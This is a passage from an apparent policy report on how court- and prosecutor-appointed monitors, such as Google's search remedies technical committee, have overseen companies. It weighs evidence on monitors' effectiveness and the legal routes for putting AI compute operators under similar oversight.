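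Mehta appointed the first three members on January 21, 2026. The Justice Department chose Tammy Savage, a former Microsoft executive; the Colorado group chose Gerry Campbell, formerly of AOL; and Google chose John Abowd, an economist at Cornell. In May, Mehta added Dirk Bergemann, a Yale economist who studies data markets and online ad auctions, and CJ Saretto, the chief technology officer of the legal services company Axiom, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*. Like Savage, Saretto used to work at Microsoft, leaving in 2015. Microsoft's Bing could gain from the remedies, but the judgment excludes only people with recent ties, and Google did not oppose the last two appointments.

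The first three members serve for three years and the other two for thirty months. Whoever chose a member can ask Mehta to reappoint that person or can pick a replacement. Abowd therefore depends on Google for a second term, which is a weakness in the design, though he is only one of five members. To remove a member midterm, a party must persuade Mehta that the member has failed to act diligently and consistently with the judgment.

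### What the committee can see

On reasonable notice, the committee can interview any Google employee, copy documents, enter buildings and use any system that Google's own staff can use. Once its members have signed a confidentiality agreement, it can also "study, interrogate, and interact with" the company's source code and algorithms, so it can test how a system behaves without relying on a written description.

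Anyone can complain to the committee about Google, and the committee can keep the complainant's name secret. The committee must investigate, meet Google's compliance officer at least once, and then tell both sides what it concluded and how Google should fix any problem.

The committee reports to the government plaintiffs every three months for three years and every six months after that. If it suspects that Google is breaking the judgment or evading its purpose, it must tell them immediately. The plaintiffs can use its reports as evidence to enforce the judgment, but nobody can use them in another case. This limit gives Google less reason to fear that frank answers will help someone else sue it.

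Apart from that, only the committee's staff, Google, the plaintiffs and Mehta may see its findings, unless he orders otherwise, and members may not make public statements about their work. The public has to rely on the plaintiffs' status reports to the court, which have been much more informative, at least on how the committee was set up, than anything published about HSBC's or Binance's monitors.

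### What it may decide

Most of the committee's powers are advisory. It recommends security standards for rivals that want Google's data, but the plaintiffs approve those standards. The plaintiffs also decide, after consulting the committee, which companies are "Qualified Competitors" and can receive the data. Mehta decides how often Google must share data about its users and how many search results a rival may take. Google can challenge any recommendation about what the judgment means or requires, and Mehta must hear the objection.

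The committee does control some details. It audits rivals' security and privacy, can allow a rival to pass Google's data to someone else, and sets the procedure by which each rival must requalify every year. The government called yearly requalification "unnecessary red tape" and preferred audits. Google answered that a company could win approval and then misuse the data or drop its plans to compete. Mehta agreed with Google because an audit might find misuse only after the damage was done. A compute operator that approves a customer once and never checks again would run the same risk.

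If Google breaks the judgment, the committee cannot punish it or order it to stop. The plaintiffs have to ask Mehta, who can hold Google in contempt. The plaintiffs include the Justice Department and dozens of states, and a state needs only to consult the others before it acts, so the states could continue if a new administration lost interest in the case. The plaintiffs can end the judgment early by notice only if the Justice Department, the Colorado group and Google all agree. Otherwise it lasts until February 2032, and for four years after that a plaintiff can still sue over earlier violations and ask for at least four more years of supervision.

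Giving the committee and the plaintiffs this much influence over the details can make it harder for Google to weaken the remedies. Tech Policy Press' *Search remedies in Google antitrust case can work* contrasts this approach with Europe's Digital Markets Act, under which Google makes the first proposal for how to comply, and argues that Google has used that freedom to undermine similar remedies there.

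### Four months before work began

The committee's first members started work in earnest 115 days after the judgment. They first needed contracts covering their services, confidentiality and protection from lawsuits, which the lawyers negotiated from January to March. All three members had signed by March 30, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), filed on May 4.

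The members then had to build an organization from nothing. In their first five weeks they set up a separate legal entity, hired a controller and a head of human resources, and bought an internet domain. They also began creating a secure computer system and looking for managers and IT staff. They sent Google their first invoices on April 8 and confirmed on April 28 that the money had arrived.

Google caused some of the delay. On April 2 the government passed on the committee's request to interview a Google employee who understood data security, so that the committee could plan how to protect the information it collected. A month later, despite regular reminders, Google had not named one. Google sent its first draft of the agreement on access to source code on April 14, more than four months after the judgment. The two sides were still negotiating in May, so the committee could not yet inspect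 the code, although it had the right to. Google was quicker with some other material, and began supplying contracts with its search partners four days after the committee demanded them.

Mehta had expected the setup to take a year and allowed for that in the judgment's six-year term. But Google can't share data about users until the committee and the plaintiffs settle how to protect users' privacy, and Google then has up to six months to put the protections in place. In April the government expected rivals to start receiving data and search results in late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 "at the earliest".

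Some remedies did not depend on the committee. The limits on Google's distribution deals took effect on February 3, and Google told the government that month that it had complied. An order for a compute operator could likewise begin with simple prohibitions while its overseers are still hiring staff.

### Paying and protecting the overseers

PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Seeks Clarity on Roles and Pay for Oversight Panel* (2026) reports that the government wanted the members to work full time for salaries comparable to those of senior Silicon Valley executives, while Google wanted them to work part time at rates closer to what expert witnesses in the case received. Google also proposed one-year terms because it expected most of the work to come early and wanted to be able to revisit pay if the workload fell. Mehta asked whether one-year terms would restart pay negotiations less than a year into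 the job.

Google's point about the workload was reasonable, since fewer reports are due under the judgment after three years. But a supervised company that renegotiates its overseers' pay every year can use the negotiations to punish those who displease it. The members signed their contracts in March, and the May status report does not disclose their pay.

The judgment gives the committee strong protection against late payment. Google must pay all reasonable costs promptly, and failing to do so violates the judgment. If Google objects to an invoice, it must do so within ten days, put the disputed amount in escrow, and prove that the charge is unreasonable. Even if Google wins the dispute, it must pay the committee's legal costs unless the committee had no substantial justification for resisting the objection. The committee needs the plaintiffs' approval to hire staff, but not Google's.

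The judgment protected the committee's members more than its staff. Google must cover members' losses if someone sues them over their work, except in cases such as gross negligence or bad faith, and no court can compel members to testify about that work. Neither protection expressly extended to employees and contractors, so in July the members asked Mehta to give staff similar protection against testifying. The two sides had agreed on wording by August 14, with an exception for willful misconduct, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) of that date. More than eight months after the judgment, they were still discussing whether and how Google would cover staff against lawsuits. The committee's legal entity is Remedies Technical Committee, Inc., according to the same filing.

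The ban on working for competitors may be a bigger obstacle to hiring. The judgment defines a competitor to include anyone who offers, or might soon offer, an AI product that answers general questions, which could cover many technology companies. The members asked for a clearer rule, and the two sides proposed a list that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Perplexity and SpaceXAI. Someone leaving the committee for a listed company within the year would need Mehta's approval and would have to state that the new job did not support the company's search, search ads or question-answering AI. For a competitor not on the list, the person could give notice and take the job unless one side objected within five business days.

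An overseer of a compute operator would recruit from the same companies. A one-year ban on working for most of the leading AI developers would be a serious sacrifice for an early-career engineer, so an order would have to offer high pay, a shorter ban or paid leave afterward. Retired executives and tenured professors would give up less, which may partly explain who sits on Google's committee.

### What Google may learn about its overseers' work

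Google has a right to object to recommendations, and it argued that it could not object properly without seeing the evidence. It wanted its lawyers to receive everything from third parties that the committee "considered". The government proposed to disclose only the material information the committee had relied on, and to let Google ask for more.

In the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) of May 20, the government reported that companies were already worried Google might find out they had spoken to the committee at all. The search engine DuckDuckGo objected that Google could see rivals' business plans. Google replied that withholding the material would deny it due process, because the recommendations affected valuable property.

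Mehta's order of May 29 mostly adopted the government's proposal. He thought automatic disclosure would discourage companies from speaking openly, and that Google, having lost at trial, was not entitled to the kind of access it would have had before trial. But he refused the Colorado group's request to hide applicants' plans to compete from everyone connected with Google. Google can seek access if it believes in good faith that it needs a plan to assess an application, and Mehta will settle any dispute. He also ruled that if Google asks a company for permission to show its information to more of Google's people and the company doesn't reply, Google may do so.

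Google did better on June 23, when Mehta said it deserved additional information about the committee. May (2026) reports in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* that he was wary of a "battle royale" but predicted that future disputes could end "very quickly". A monitor at a data center would face a similar conflict. Customers and employees might stay silent if the operator could read what they said, but the operator would need to see enough of the evidence to answer an accusation.

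### The appeals and the position in December 2026

Both sides appealed, and the federal appeals court in Washington is hearing the appeals together while the committee works, according to Legaltech Monitor's *Google, DOJ appeal remedies decision as US judge hires technical committee* (2026). In May Mehta refused to pause the remedies because rivals would receive nothing for months, so Google faced no immediate harm. The government must give 45 days' notice before the first rival gets access, so that Google can ask for a pause again.

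MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing ad revenue with Apple and others. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. If it overturns the monopoly ruling, the committee will probably lose its legal basis.

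The plaintiffs filed their third status report on November 10 and a supplement three days later, according to the US Department of Justice's case page, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. The supplement included a statement from the committee.

Google has come under outside oversight in two other antitrust cases. A separate technical committee oversees an injunction that Epic Games won over Google's app store. The committee accepted Google's plan to put rival app stores on a page apart from ordinary search results, but by July the two companies were asking the judge to resolve a dispute over the plan, according to MLex's *Google, Epic raise app store antitrust compliance dispute with US judge* (2026). Expert approval evidently does not end a dispute when a party can still go to court. In September, a ruling on Google's advertising technology left that business intact but required an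 antitrust monitor, Hale (2026) reports in *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules*.

### Microsoft's committee

Mehta's committee is modeled on the three-person committee that oversaw Microsoft under its 2002 antitrust judgment. Microsoft and the government each chose one member, and those two chose the third. Among other things, Microsoft had to let rivals license the protocols, or communication rules, that Windows computers used to exchange information with its server software. Rivals could use the protocols only if Microsoft documented them accurately.

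The committee's engineers tested the documents by trying to build working software from them, and found so many errors and gaps that Microsoft had to start rewriting them in 2006. A lawyer checking whether Microsoft had published the documents on time would have missed most of these problems. The judgment was due to expire in November 2007, but Microsoft had still not fixed the documents, so the court extended much of it to 2009 and then to May 2011.

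Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google*, call Microsoft's committee instrumental. That seems right about the documentation, but it is much harder to tell whether the committee restored competition, because smartphones and web services were making Windows less important anyway.

In a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center, Arnao and colleagues set out how Google's committee should be formed, organized and run. They treat the committee as an independent body whose technical work will help determine whether the remedies succeed. The report's contributors include academics and lawyers, but also employees of DuckDuckGo and the advertising company adMarketplace, which could gain from strict enforcement. By the time the report appeared in April 2026, the committee's members had spent two months negotiating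 their contracts. Courts could avoid some of that delay by attaching standard contracts to the order, with terms for pay, confidentiality, lawsuits and code access.

### How far the example carries over to AI safety

The committee oversees competition. It can examine Gemini to see whether Google is using its search monopoly to promote Gemini, but it is not assigned to test whether the model is dangerous or to find out who rents Google's computers and why. A safety order would need different experts and tests, even if it copied the access clauses word for word.

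The committee also gets help from Google's rivals, who want Google's data, know what good data looks like, and will complain if they don't get it. A safety overseer would lack this help. If a data center let a customer secretly train a dangerous model, there might be no rival with a reason to complain and no victim until later, so the overseer would have to find the problem without them.

Mehta imposed the judgment after Google lost at trial, whereas companies agreed to most of the other arrangements. Once the government has proved an antitrust violation, courts resolve doubts about the remedy in its favor, and Mehta did so on several disputed terms. A compute operator negotiating a consent decree could bargain for weaker access or a smaller budget. But it would have less reason to appeal terms it had accepted, and the government would not need five years to get from a complaint to an order.

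## How well monitors have worked: the cases compared and studies of many firms

The table compares the cases as they stood in early December 2026. Boeing appears twice because its 2021 and 2025 agreements differed so much.

| Case | Who chose the overseer | Who could halt operations | What ended the oversight | What became public | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott, 2022 | Abbott | The FDA, immediately | Nothing yet; Abbott can seek release in August 2027 at the earliest | The decree and FDA inspection results, but not the audits | No contaminated formula is known to have left the plant; workers alleged skipped swabs |
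| Volkswagen, 2017 | The government, from Volkswagen's three candidates | Nobody under the settlements | The monitor's certification in 2020 | Yearly audit reports, but not the monitor's reports | No new emissions fraud has come to light |
| Boeing, 2021 | No overseer | The FAA could limit production | The three-year term ran out | The agreement | A door plug blew out in flight, and prosecutors declared a breach |
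| Boeing, 2025 | Boeing, with prosecutors' approval | The FAA can limit production | Nothing yet; the term normally runs until at least late May 2027 | The agreement, but not the consultant's reports | Too early to judge |
| PG&E, 2017 | Prosecutors and PG&E jointly | The state regulator, in theory | The five-year probation term ran out | A final report and several letters to the judge | More than 100 wildfire deaths during probation; none from 2023 to 2025 |
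| HSBC, 2012 | The Justice Department had final approval | Nobody under the agreement | The five-year term ran out | Short summaries | A British fine in 2021 for weak controls between 2010 and 2018 |
| Binance, 2023 | The government | Nobody, outside the United States | Nothing yet; the two terms run to about 2027 and 2029 | Nothing from either monitor | Alleged flows of money to Iran and a federal inquiry |
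| ZTE, 2017 and 2018 | The Commerce Department chose the coordinator | The Commerce Department | Probation reached its legal limit in 2022; the coordinator stays until 2028 | Court rulings, but not the coordinator's reports | A visa scheme at a subsidiary and an investigation into suspected bribery |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No overseer | The Commerce Department | The department withdrew its controls after 18 days | Anthropic's account and parts of the department's letters | Both models returned to service |
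| Google, 2025 | The Justice Department, a group of states and Google | Nobody under the judgment | Nothing yet; the judgment lasts until 2032 | The plaintiffs' status reports | Too early to judge |

Of the companies compared here, Volkswagen is the only one whose oversight ended because an overseer certified that it had met a standard. At HSBC and PG&E, oversight ended because its term expired, so a monitor's departure is weak evidence that a company has reformed.

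None of the overseers could halt operations. In some cases a regulator with its own powers could, such as the FDA or the Commerce Department, but nobody else could. A monitor's findings therefore protect the public only if a regulator, prosecutor or judge acts on them, or if the company fears that one will.

The public learned the most about Volkswagen, PG&E and Google, all of which were under court supervision. But a court order doesn't guarantee openness, since the audits required by Abbott's decree are secret.

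The table shows no clear link between who chose the overseer and how the company behaved. Abbott picked its own expert and has had a fairly clean record since. The government chose Binance's monitors, and Binance faces the most serious current allegations. Ten prominent cases can't settle the question, though, because nobody knows what these companies would have done without oversight. To estimate that, researchers need many companies, some with monitors and some without.

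### A study of 193 agreements

The best evidence of this kind comes from *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023), which covers 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department made with listed companies from 2001 to 2019. Of these, 59 required a monitor. The researchers counted each company's violations in Violation Tracker, the nonprofit Good Jobs First's database of penalties from 47 federal agencies.

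Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes over time in two groups. Suppose violations fall from 10 a year to 7 at companies with monitors, and from 10 to 9 at companies without them. Something other than monitors presumably explains the drop of one that both groups share, so the estimated effect of monitors is the remaining drop of two. The method works if violations would have changed by the same amount in both groups without monitors. Gallo and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the years before the agreements, which is some reassurance.

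The comparison suggests that monitors reduced companies' violations by 18% to 25%, but only while they were on site. After the monitors left, the researchers could no longer detect a difference, and they concluded that companies had returned to their old level of violations.

That conclusion is somewhat firmer than the numbers support. The main estimate for the years after the monitor left is still a reduction of about 9%, with a margin of error from a reduction of roughly 26% to an increase of about 12%. The benefit probably shrank, but some of it may have lasted.

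The researchers also used software to score the question-and-answer part of companies' calls with investors, where managers are less scripted, for words related to ethics and compliance. Scores rose by 24% to 28% while a monitor was on site. The paper describes a distinct decline after the monitor left, but its table shows an average improvement at least as large in the later years. That later improvement could be chance, because the results varied so much between companies.

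At companies with monitors, improvements in these scores lasted longer when the monitor had done the job before or served a longer term. About a quarter of the monitors had that experience, and the average term was 31 months. Neither experience nor a longer term was linked to fewer violations, although with so few monitors a real effect would have been hard to detect. Managers can also change what they tell investors more easily than they can change how thousands of employees behave.

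### How much weight the result can bear

Gallo and colleagues calculate that a reduction of 18% to 25% means 8 to 12 fewer violations, based on the sample average of 46 per company. But those 46 violations cover the twenty years from 2000 to 2019. At that rate, a company would have about six violations in 31 months, and the monitor would prevent only 1 to 1.5 of them. A few companies with very long records also raise the average. The median company had 20 violations in twenty years, so the same reduction would prevent about half a violation over 31 months.

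The database counts only violations that an agency found and penalized, often years after they happened. Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, point out that the government publishes detailed statistics on robbery but doesn't measure corporate crime at all. They looked for other signs of it and found that three had risen during the 2010s:

- banks' reports of suspicious activity involving their own insiders
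- consumers' complaints about financial companies
- whistleblowers' tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets

Each increase could partly reflect more reporting. They still show how much possible misconduct never appears in a count of penalties.

A monitor could also lower the count of violations without changing the company's behavior, if other agencies inspect the company less during the monitorship. Gallo and colleagues tested this with the Environmental Protection Agency's inspections and found no significant drop. Among companies the agency had ever inspected, though, they estimated roughly 23% fewer inspections during a monitorship. That difference could be chance, but it's about as large as the fall in violations, so the test doesn't rule out this explanation.

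Nearly half of the monitorships followed foreign bribery cases, but more than 60% of the violations in the database concerned employment or the environment. When the researchers left out violations of the type that had led to each agreement, the result hardly changed. So most of the improvement was probably in conduct the monitor had not been hired to fix. A monitor may make a company more careful in general, or the company may have been making other changes at the same time. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether a monitor stops a company from repeating its original offense.

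Prosecutors did not assign monitors at random. They were about 20 percentage points less likely to require one when the company had reported itself, and more likely to when the penalty was large or the company had few independent directors. Gallo and colleagues therefore matched companies on these and other features, and then on the wording of the agreements. Most versions of the analysis gave reductions between 18% and 32%, though the evidence was weaker when they matched on wording. They also calculated that unmeasured differences between the groups would need to be at least twice as influential as the measured ones to explain the whole effect. Policy shifts between administrations also help the comparison, because they led prosecutors to treat similar companies differently for reasons unrelated to the companies' conduct.

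The study leaves out guilty pleas, court decrees and agency orders, which account for most of the cases in the table. Only HSBC's agreement met the sample's criteria for type and date. None of the 59 monitorships in the study involved a utility or an environmental offense. The result is therefore good evidence about monitors who report to prosecutors, but only indirect evidence about monitors who report to a judge or inspect physical equipment.

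### What monitors cost

Companies rarely disclose what they pay a monitor. Gallo and colleagues estimate from press reports and conversations with lawyers that a whole monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million on average, including the lawyers and accountants on the monitor's team. One reportedly cost $130 million. The monitor's own share would be $8 million to $10.7 million for 31 months of full-time work at $1,500 to $2,000 an hour.

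The total cost is about 2% of the average net income of the companies in the sample, but it can exceed the penalty, since the median payment under the 193 agreements was about $17 million. If a typical monitorship prevents one or one and a half recorded violations, preventing each one costs roughly $20 million to $50 million. The study counts a routine workplace fine and a pipeline explosion as one violation each, though spending that much is excellent value only when the violation prevented is as serious as the explosion, and poor value for the fine.

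Monitoring may also reduce innovation. After their monitors left, companies applied for fewer patents than similar companies that had never been monitored. The paper gives the difference as "43 fewer patents", but the figures in its table imply 43%. The estimated value of the patents, based on how share prices moved when they were granted, fell by 56%. Research spending was also lower while the monitor was on site. Gallo and colleagues suggest that monitored companies avoid risky projects, which might also explain why managers later lose interest in compliance. All three results are only weakly significant, so they could realistically be due to chance. Companies in serious legal trouble may also have had other reasons to cut research.

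Complaints about cost go back to the early years of monitoring. In June 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Corporate Crime* that officials at six of twelve companies thought their monitor's work was too broad and had cost more than they expected. Four of those companies felt they had too little leverage to object, partly because their prosecution agreements did not clearly define the monitor's job. By November, more than half of the 13 companies GAO had contacted had raised concerns about cost, scope or the amount of work completed. Some didn't know they could take such a dispute to the Justice Department, and others were reluctant to try.

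These interviews covered few companies, and each had a financial reason to complain. But the vague assignments were a real weakness, and the Justice Department's current rules on budgets and regular meetings address much of it.

### How prosecutors chose monitors

GAO also found that monitors had been chosen informally, with candidates usually coming from personal acquaintance or colleagues' recommendations. Its June review covered 26 agreements that required a monitor. In twelve, the company proposed one or more candidates and prosecutors approved or chose one. In seven, prosecutors chose the monitor themselves. In three, the two sides worked from separate lists, and in one the company chose alone. Prosecutors gave no details about the other three.

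Of 42 monitors whom companies had hired by the autumn of 2009, 23 had once worked for the Justice Department, and they had left an average of 13 years earlier. Some companies wanted a monitor who understood prosecutors, while others worried that a former department employee would not be impartial. GAO found that prosecutors had followed the department's 2008 rules in the first four selections made under them, but had not fully documented two. The deputy attorney general had approved one of these two by telephone. The department began keeping a written checklist that August.

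GAO's most important finding, reported in December 2009, was that the Justice Department had no measure of whether its agreements reduced corporate crime. GAO suggested tracking whether companies offended again and whether they carried out the terms of their agreements, and the department agreed to develop measures. Data on whether companies carried out the terms are easier to collect but much less useful, because a company can carry out every term and still break the law.

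GAO's review also helps explain what Gallo and colleagues were comparing, because it shows that companies without monitors still had some supervision. In 18 of the agreements GAO reviewed, prosecutors required a better compliance program but no monitor. In four of these, they relied on an overseer that a regulator had already required, and in nine, they expected the regulator to tell them about breaches. In the other five, they depended on the company's own documents or certificates. The estimated effect of a monitor is therefore probably the benefit over lighter supervision, and the benefit over no supervision could be larger.

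### Other studies of prosecution agreements

Other researchers have asked whether prosecution agreements work better than convictions. The advocacy group Public Citizen thinks they don't. In *Soft on Corporate Crime*, it argues that these agreements do not prevent companies from offending again, and points to large multinationals that have avoided prosecution more than once.

Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, compared listed American companies that settled federal criminal cases between 2003 and 2018. This is a fairer test than a list of repeat offenders, which can't show whether convictions would have stopped them. After adjusting for other differences, Shirley found that companies with agreements were less likely than those that pleaded guilty to be prosecuted again or to face SEC action over their accounts, even though most repeat offenders had settled through agreements.

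But companies with agreements were more likely than those with pleas to break federal, state or local regulations after settling. They may have fixed the problems prosecutors cared about and neglected the rest, or regulators may have watched them more closely. Shirley's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of monitors, since most agreements had none. It does suggest that the choice between a plea and an agreement has more effect on which kinds of misconduct recur than on whether any recurs.

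Shirley also cites Files and colleagues (2022), who found that companies with monitors paid lower audit fees and that investors trusted their accounts more. Monitors may therefore save companies part of what they cost. Markoff (2013), also cited by Shirley, found that none of the companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 went out of business as a result. Arthur Andersen's collapse may therefore have been unusual, and prosecutors may have more freedom to seek convictions than they think. But prosecutors may have spared the companies most likely to fail. If so, convicting every company would be riskier than Markoff's finding implies.

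Kaleb Byars, a law professor at Mercer University, examined the 39 deferred prosecution agreements made between 2021 and 2024. About two-thirds set penalties below the lowest figure in the federal sentencing guidelines, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kaleb Byars on the Case for Judicial Review of Deferred Prosecution Agreements*. Byars (2025) wants judges to review these agreements properly. A low penalty doesn't prove that a deal was bad, because such discounts often reward cooperation, as Volkswagen's did. But a judge with real power to review an agreement could ask what the public got in return, including whether the company had to accept a monitor.

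Most of the twelve judges who answered GAO's questions in 2009 had played little part in the agreements before them. The people GAO interviewed mentioned more disadvantages than advantages to a larger role for judges, especially judges' lack of time and the constitutional limits on their power over prosecutors. The advantages included having a neutral person to settle disputes with a monitor.

Police departments and jails under consent decrees also provide evidence on monitors who report to a judge, but these studies of companies don't cover them. These agencies resemble PG&E more than Volkswagen, because a city can't close its police force and a fine would fall on taxpayers. New York City was held in contempt over its jails even though they had a court-appointed monitor. Public agencies lack the profit motive and shareholders that make some corporate penalties work, so their results would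 be a poor guide to how a company would respond.

### Why monitors help or fail

One reason to have a monitor is to get information the government can't get by itself. Prosecutors in several offices told GAO that they lacked the time or expertise to oversee a company's reforms. In one commodities trading case, the monitor's staff included experts in that market, while the prosecutors' office had none. A monitor inside the company can also find problems nobody was looking for. The drugmaker Bristol-Myers Squibb signed a deferred prosecution agreement over securities fraud in 2005. Its monitor then uncovered unrelated antitrust violations, Gallo and colleagues report, and the chief executive lost his job.

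Monitors are outsiders, and they know less about a business than the people who run it. Of the monitors Gallo and colleagues could identify, 86% had law degrees and 72% were former prosecutors. That background is more useful for judging an investigation or a whistleblower system than for judging engine software or the condition of a utility pole, unless the monitor hires technical experts. PG&E's monitor learned most about dangerous trees by sending inspectors to look at them.

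A second explanation is leverage, since information changes little unless the company has a reason to respond. Arlen and Kahan (2017), in *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution*, describe how federal officials now use the threat of prosecution to change companies' compliance programs, management structures and even the scope of their business. A monitor can use that threat to get a company to act. Most monitors can only make recommendations, but Bristol-Myers Squibb's could require any step he thought necessary to comply with the agreement, and the Justice Department saw his reports before senior managers did.

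The threat of prosecution can weaken over time. *An Equilibrium Model of Deferred Prosecution Agreements* (Grenadier and Grenadier, 2024) treats an agreement as something like a financial option. A breach looks very damaging to the company when it signs, but the company can reconsider later, when a prosecution may look less likely to succeed. In the model, the option to reconsider is most valuable when the agreement is long and the outcome of a trial is uncertain. Boeing's history fits the model reasonably well. Prosecutors declared a breach in 2024, but a year later they cited the risk of losing at trial and accepted weaker supervision than they had first demanded.

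Large companies may also feel less pressure from fines. Lund and Sarin found that companies prosecuted more than once were much larger than one-time offenders. The repeat offenders' fines were about twice as large on average, but tiny relative to the companies' size. Governments are often least willing to close these companies, so a monitor has little to threaten them with.

A monitor with enough information and leverage may still go easy on the company. This is called capture, and it can happen when the monitor comes to share the managers' view of the business or hopes for more work from them. Monitors have some protection that ordinary auditors lack, because they serve for a fixed period and the company can't simply replace them. Bans on later employment also help. The risk might seem greatest with repeat monitors, because companies often propose the candidates and could favor those with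 a reputation for leniency. The longer-lasting improvements under experienced monitors are mild evidence against this, but only managers' own accounts show those improvements.

Even an independent monitor can end up checking only that a compliance program exists, not whether it works. The company writes policies, trains its staff and counts the training sessions, and the monitor reports that the program is in place. In 2003 Larry Thompson, then deputy attorney general and later Volkswagen's monitor, told prosecutors to make sure that companies' controls were effective and not "mere paper programs", as Shirley recounts. Checking results is better than checking paperwork, but a company can still meet a target without doing what the target was meant to achieve. PG&E met its target for miles of tree work partly by counting miles where no tree needed trimming.

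Gallo and colleagues found that violations fell while monitors were present but that the improvement faded after they left. This pattern fits leverage best, because the monitor's departure usually coincides with the end of the threat of prosecution. Violations should not have fallen at all if monitors only ticked boxes, and the improvement should have been easier to see after they left if they usually reformed companies for good. If leverage is the right explanation, a company that remains dangerous needs some form of inspection and a believable penalty for as long as the danger lasts, and a monitor's three-year term will often be too short.

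## Which laws could put a compute operator under such an order

However dangerous a company's business is, a court can supervise it only if somebody sues or charges it under a law, or if a law already gives a regulator power over it. Congress has not passed a law on the safety of AI data centers, so for now the government would have to use laws written for other purposes.

The law a suit is brought under also limits what a consent decree can contain. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a decree must fall within the general scope of the lawsuit and further the aims of the law on which the suit is based. Within those limits, the parties can agree to more than a judge could have ordered after a trial. If a data center operator were sued over air pollution, it could therefore agree to extra pollution checks, but a judge might not approve a decree that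 also required it to screen customers for dangerous AI projects.

### Export control and sanctions

The best existing basis for an order about customers is probably export control law. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia's chips in overseas data centers without importing them. An operator can't follow the rule without knowing who rents its machines, including customers who come through resellers.

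If an operator broke the rule, Commerce could settle with it much as it did with ZTE, through a fine, a suspended denial order and a coordinator with access to customer records. Commerce would also have clearer legal authority than when it suspended Anthropic's models in June, because export law clearly covers shipping physical goods such as chips abroad. But the rule is about China, so an order based on it would not easily extend to an American customer training a dangerous model.

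Sanctions law could also lead to such an order. It covers services as well as goods, so an operator that rented machines to a sanctioned customer could face a settlement like the one Binance reached with the Treasury.

### The gas turbines at Southaven

Environmental law has already led to an agreement with a large compute operator. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, runs its own data centers and is also the frontier developer that trains the Grok models. It installed gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power the Colossus 2 data center. Emails from regulators showed that 59 of the turbines had no permit, about twice the number the company had admitted, according to *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026). The NAACP, a civil rights organization, accused the company of violating the Clean Air Act.

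In late July 2026, SpaceXAI agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines at its Southaven site (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The company said this would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*), and in September dozens of temporary turbines were still powering its expansion (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*). SpaceXAI can therefore keep its computers running while it replaces the power supply, much as Genzyme kept making its drugs while it repaired its plant.

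The reported terms cover the turbines, not what anyone does with the computers. No American data-center operator appears to be under a consent decree over its customers' use of its machines. Such a decree would need independent checks. SpaceXAI's own turbine figure was wrong by about half, and finding out what a customer is training is much harder than counting turbines.

In June the Justice Department intervened on xAI's behalf in a lawsuit over the turbines, and the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security. The Defense Department also revealed that the military had used Grok to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war, according to DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*. The Justice Department normally brings major Clean Air Act cases, as it did against Volkswagen. When it supports the defendant instead, enforcement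 depends on states or private groups, which can also sue under that law.

### Consumer protection and state AI laws

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads its customers. In 2025 it finalized an order against GoDaddy, a web-hosting company that it accused of misrepresenting its security. GoDaddy must run a security program and have an independent assessor review it every two years. A compute operator that promised to screen its customers but didn't could face a similar order. The FTC's case would depend heavily on what the operator had promised, so an operator could reduce its risk by promising less.

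State AI laws mostly concern developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer might accept a monitor to settle a lawsuit under the act, but the act does not apply to a company that only rents out machines.

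### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. He took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill had five original cosponsors, including Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan, and its sponsors want national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). It had not become law by early December. If it is not enacted before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

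The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the largest developers something close to a permanent monitor. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such a model counts as "very large" if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department.

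The verifier would report at least every six months, to Commerce and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether it considered the response adequate. Most of the monitors' reports in the earlier cases stayed secret, but the developer would have to publish each of these within 30 days, with trade secrets and security details removed.

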